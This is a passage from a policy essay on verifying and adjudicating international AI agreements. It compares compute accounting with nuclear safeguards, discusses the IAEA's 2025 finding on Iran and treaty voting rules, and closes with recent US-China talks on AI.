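Detecting a loss of 8 kg therefore requires a σ of no more than 2.7 kg. A large plant might process 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an error of 1%, or a σ of 80 kg. Inspectors would then meet the 90% detection goal only for losses of at least about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities. If the operator removed 8 kg, the alarm would go off 6% of the time, hardly more often than if nothing were missing. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

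Compute accounting has the same weakness. A state with 100,000 chips like those in the earlier examples, running all year at 40% utilization, would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If inspectors could measure that total with a standard deviation of 1%, a hidden run would have to use about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for them to have a 90% chance of detecting it. To enforce a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, they would need other evidence, such as re-run training segments or whistleblower reports.

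### The 2025 finding on Iran

An alarm at a nuclear plant starts an inquiry. The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, not the inspectors, decides whether the state has broken its obligations. The board consists of 35 governments and decides by majority vote, and the agency's statute sets no standard of proof for that vote.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found uranium particles at sites that Iran had never declared, and they did not consider Iran's explanations credible. In May 2025 the agency reported that three of the sites had belonged to a secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On June 12, its Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with Russia and China voting against and 11 members abstaining. The resolution relied on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and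 activities, so the Board did not have to establish that a significant quantity of nuclear material was missing.

The finding did not mean that Iran was building a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said days later that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, although it had been planning the operation for months. In July, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, which then could not verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium for months.

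A body that finds a state uncooperative should also announce what it has not found, because other governments may treat the finding as proof of something worse.

### Who would decide under an AI agreement

Proposals for AI agreements cover detecting violations in much more depth than judging them. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their comparison of eight proposals stops once someone has detected a violation. They leave open what should trigger a response, what response would deter violations, and how the members would settle disputes. They also do not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. These are large gaps, because nobody can choose a sensible standard of proof without knowing the consequences of a finding.

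One of the eight proposals, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, settles some doubts without an accusation. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, if inspectors can't get enough assurance about what certain chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. Inspectors then keep checking that they are off. In effect, the state has to show that its chips are being used lawfully. This is fair only if inspectors explain what would satisfy them. Otherwise, a rival could halt lawful work by refusing to be convinced.

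Baker and colleagues suggest presuming a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or defining the refusal as a procedural violation. The second option seems better because a state may refuse out of fear of espionage, and a finding that it broke the inspection rules would be true whatever its motive. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action when a verification tool can also be used for enforcement. That would make abuse harder, but it could let an ally of the accused state block action.

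Voting rules can matter as much as the standard of proof. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of another member's site at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, requires 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection. The first rule suits AI inspections better, because a regulator who sees a 43% probability of a violation has good reason to look further, and a vote to approve the inspection might fail for political reasons.

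A public accusation needs more protection against politics. An agreement could have a technical panel publish its estimate, error rates and any competing explanations before governments vote. Governments could still side with their allies, but everyone would see whether the evidence supported their votes. The panel should include experts from the accused state, who would be most likely to notice a mistake like the one about the rock under Nevada.

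### The talks between the United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

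US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. These commitments are too general for an inspector to verify, and neither leader's public account explains how one country would check the other's compliance.

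The United States and China could start by having their experts estimate the size of a few training runs in each other's data centres and compare the estimates with the true figures. Each side would then learn the size and direction of its errors before accusing the other of a violation. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured each other's nuclear tests two years before the Senate approved the treaty.
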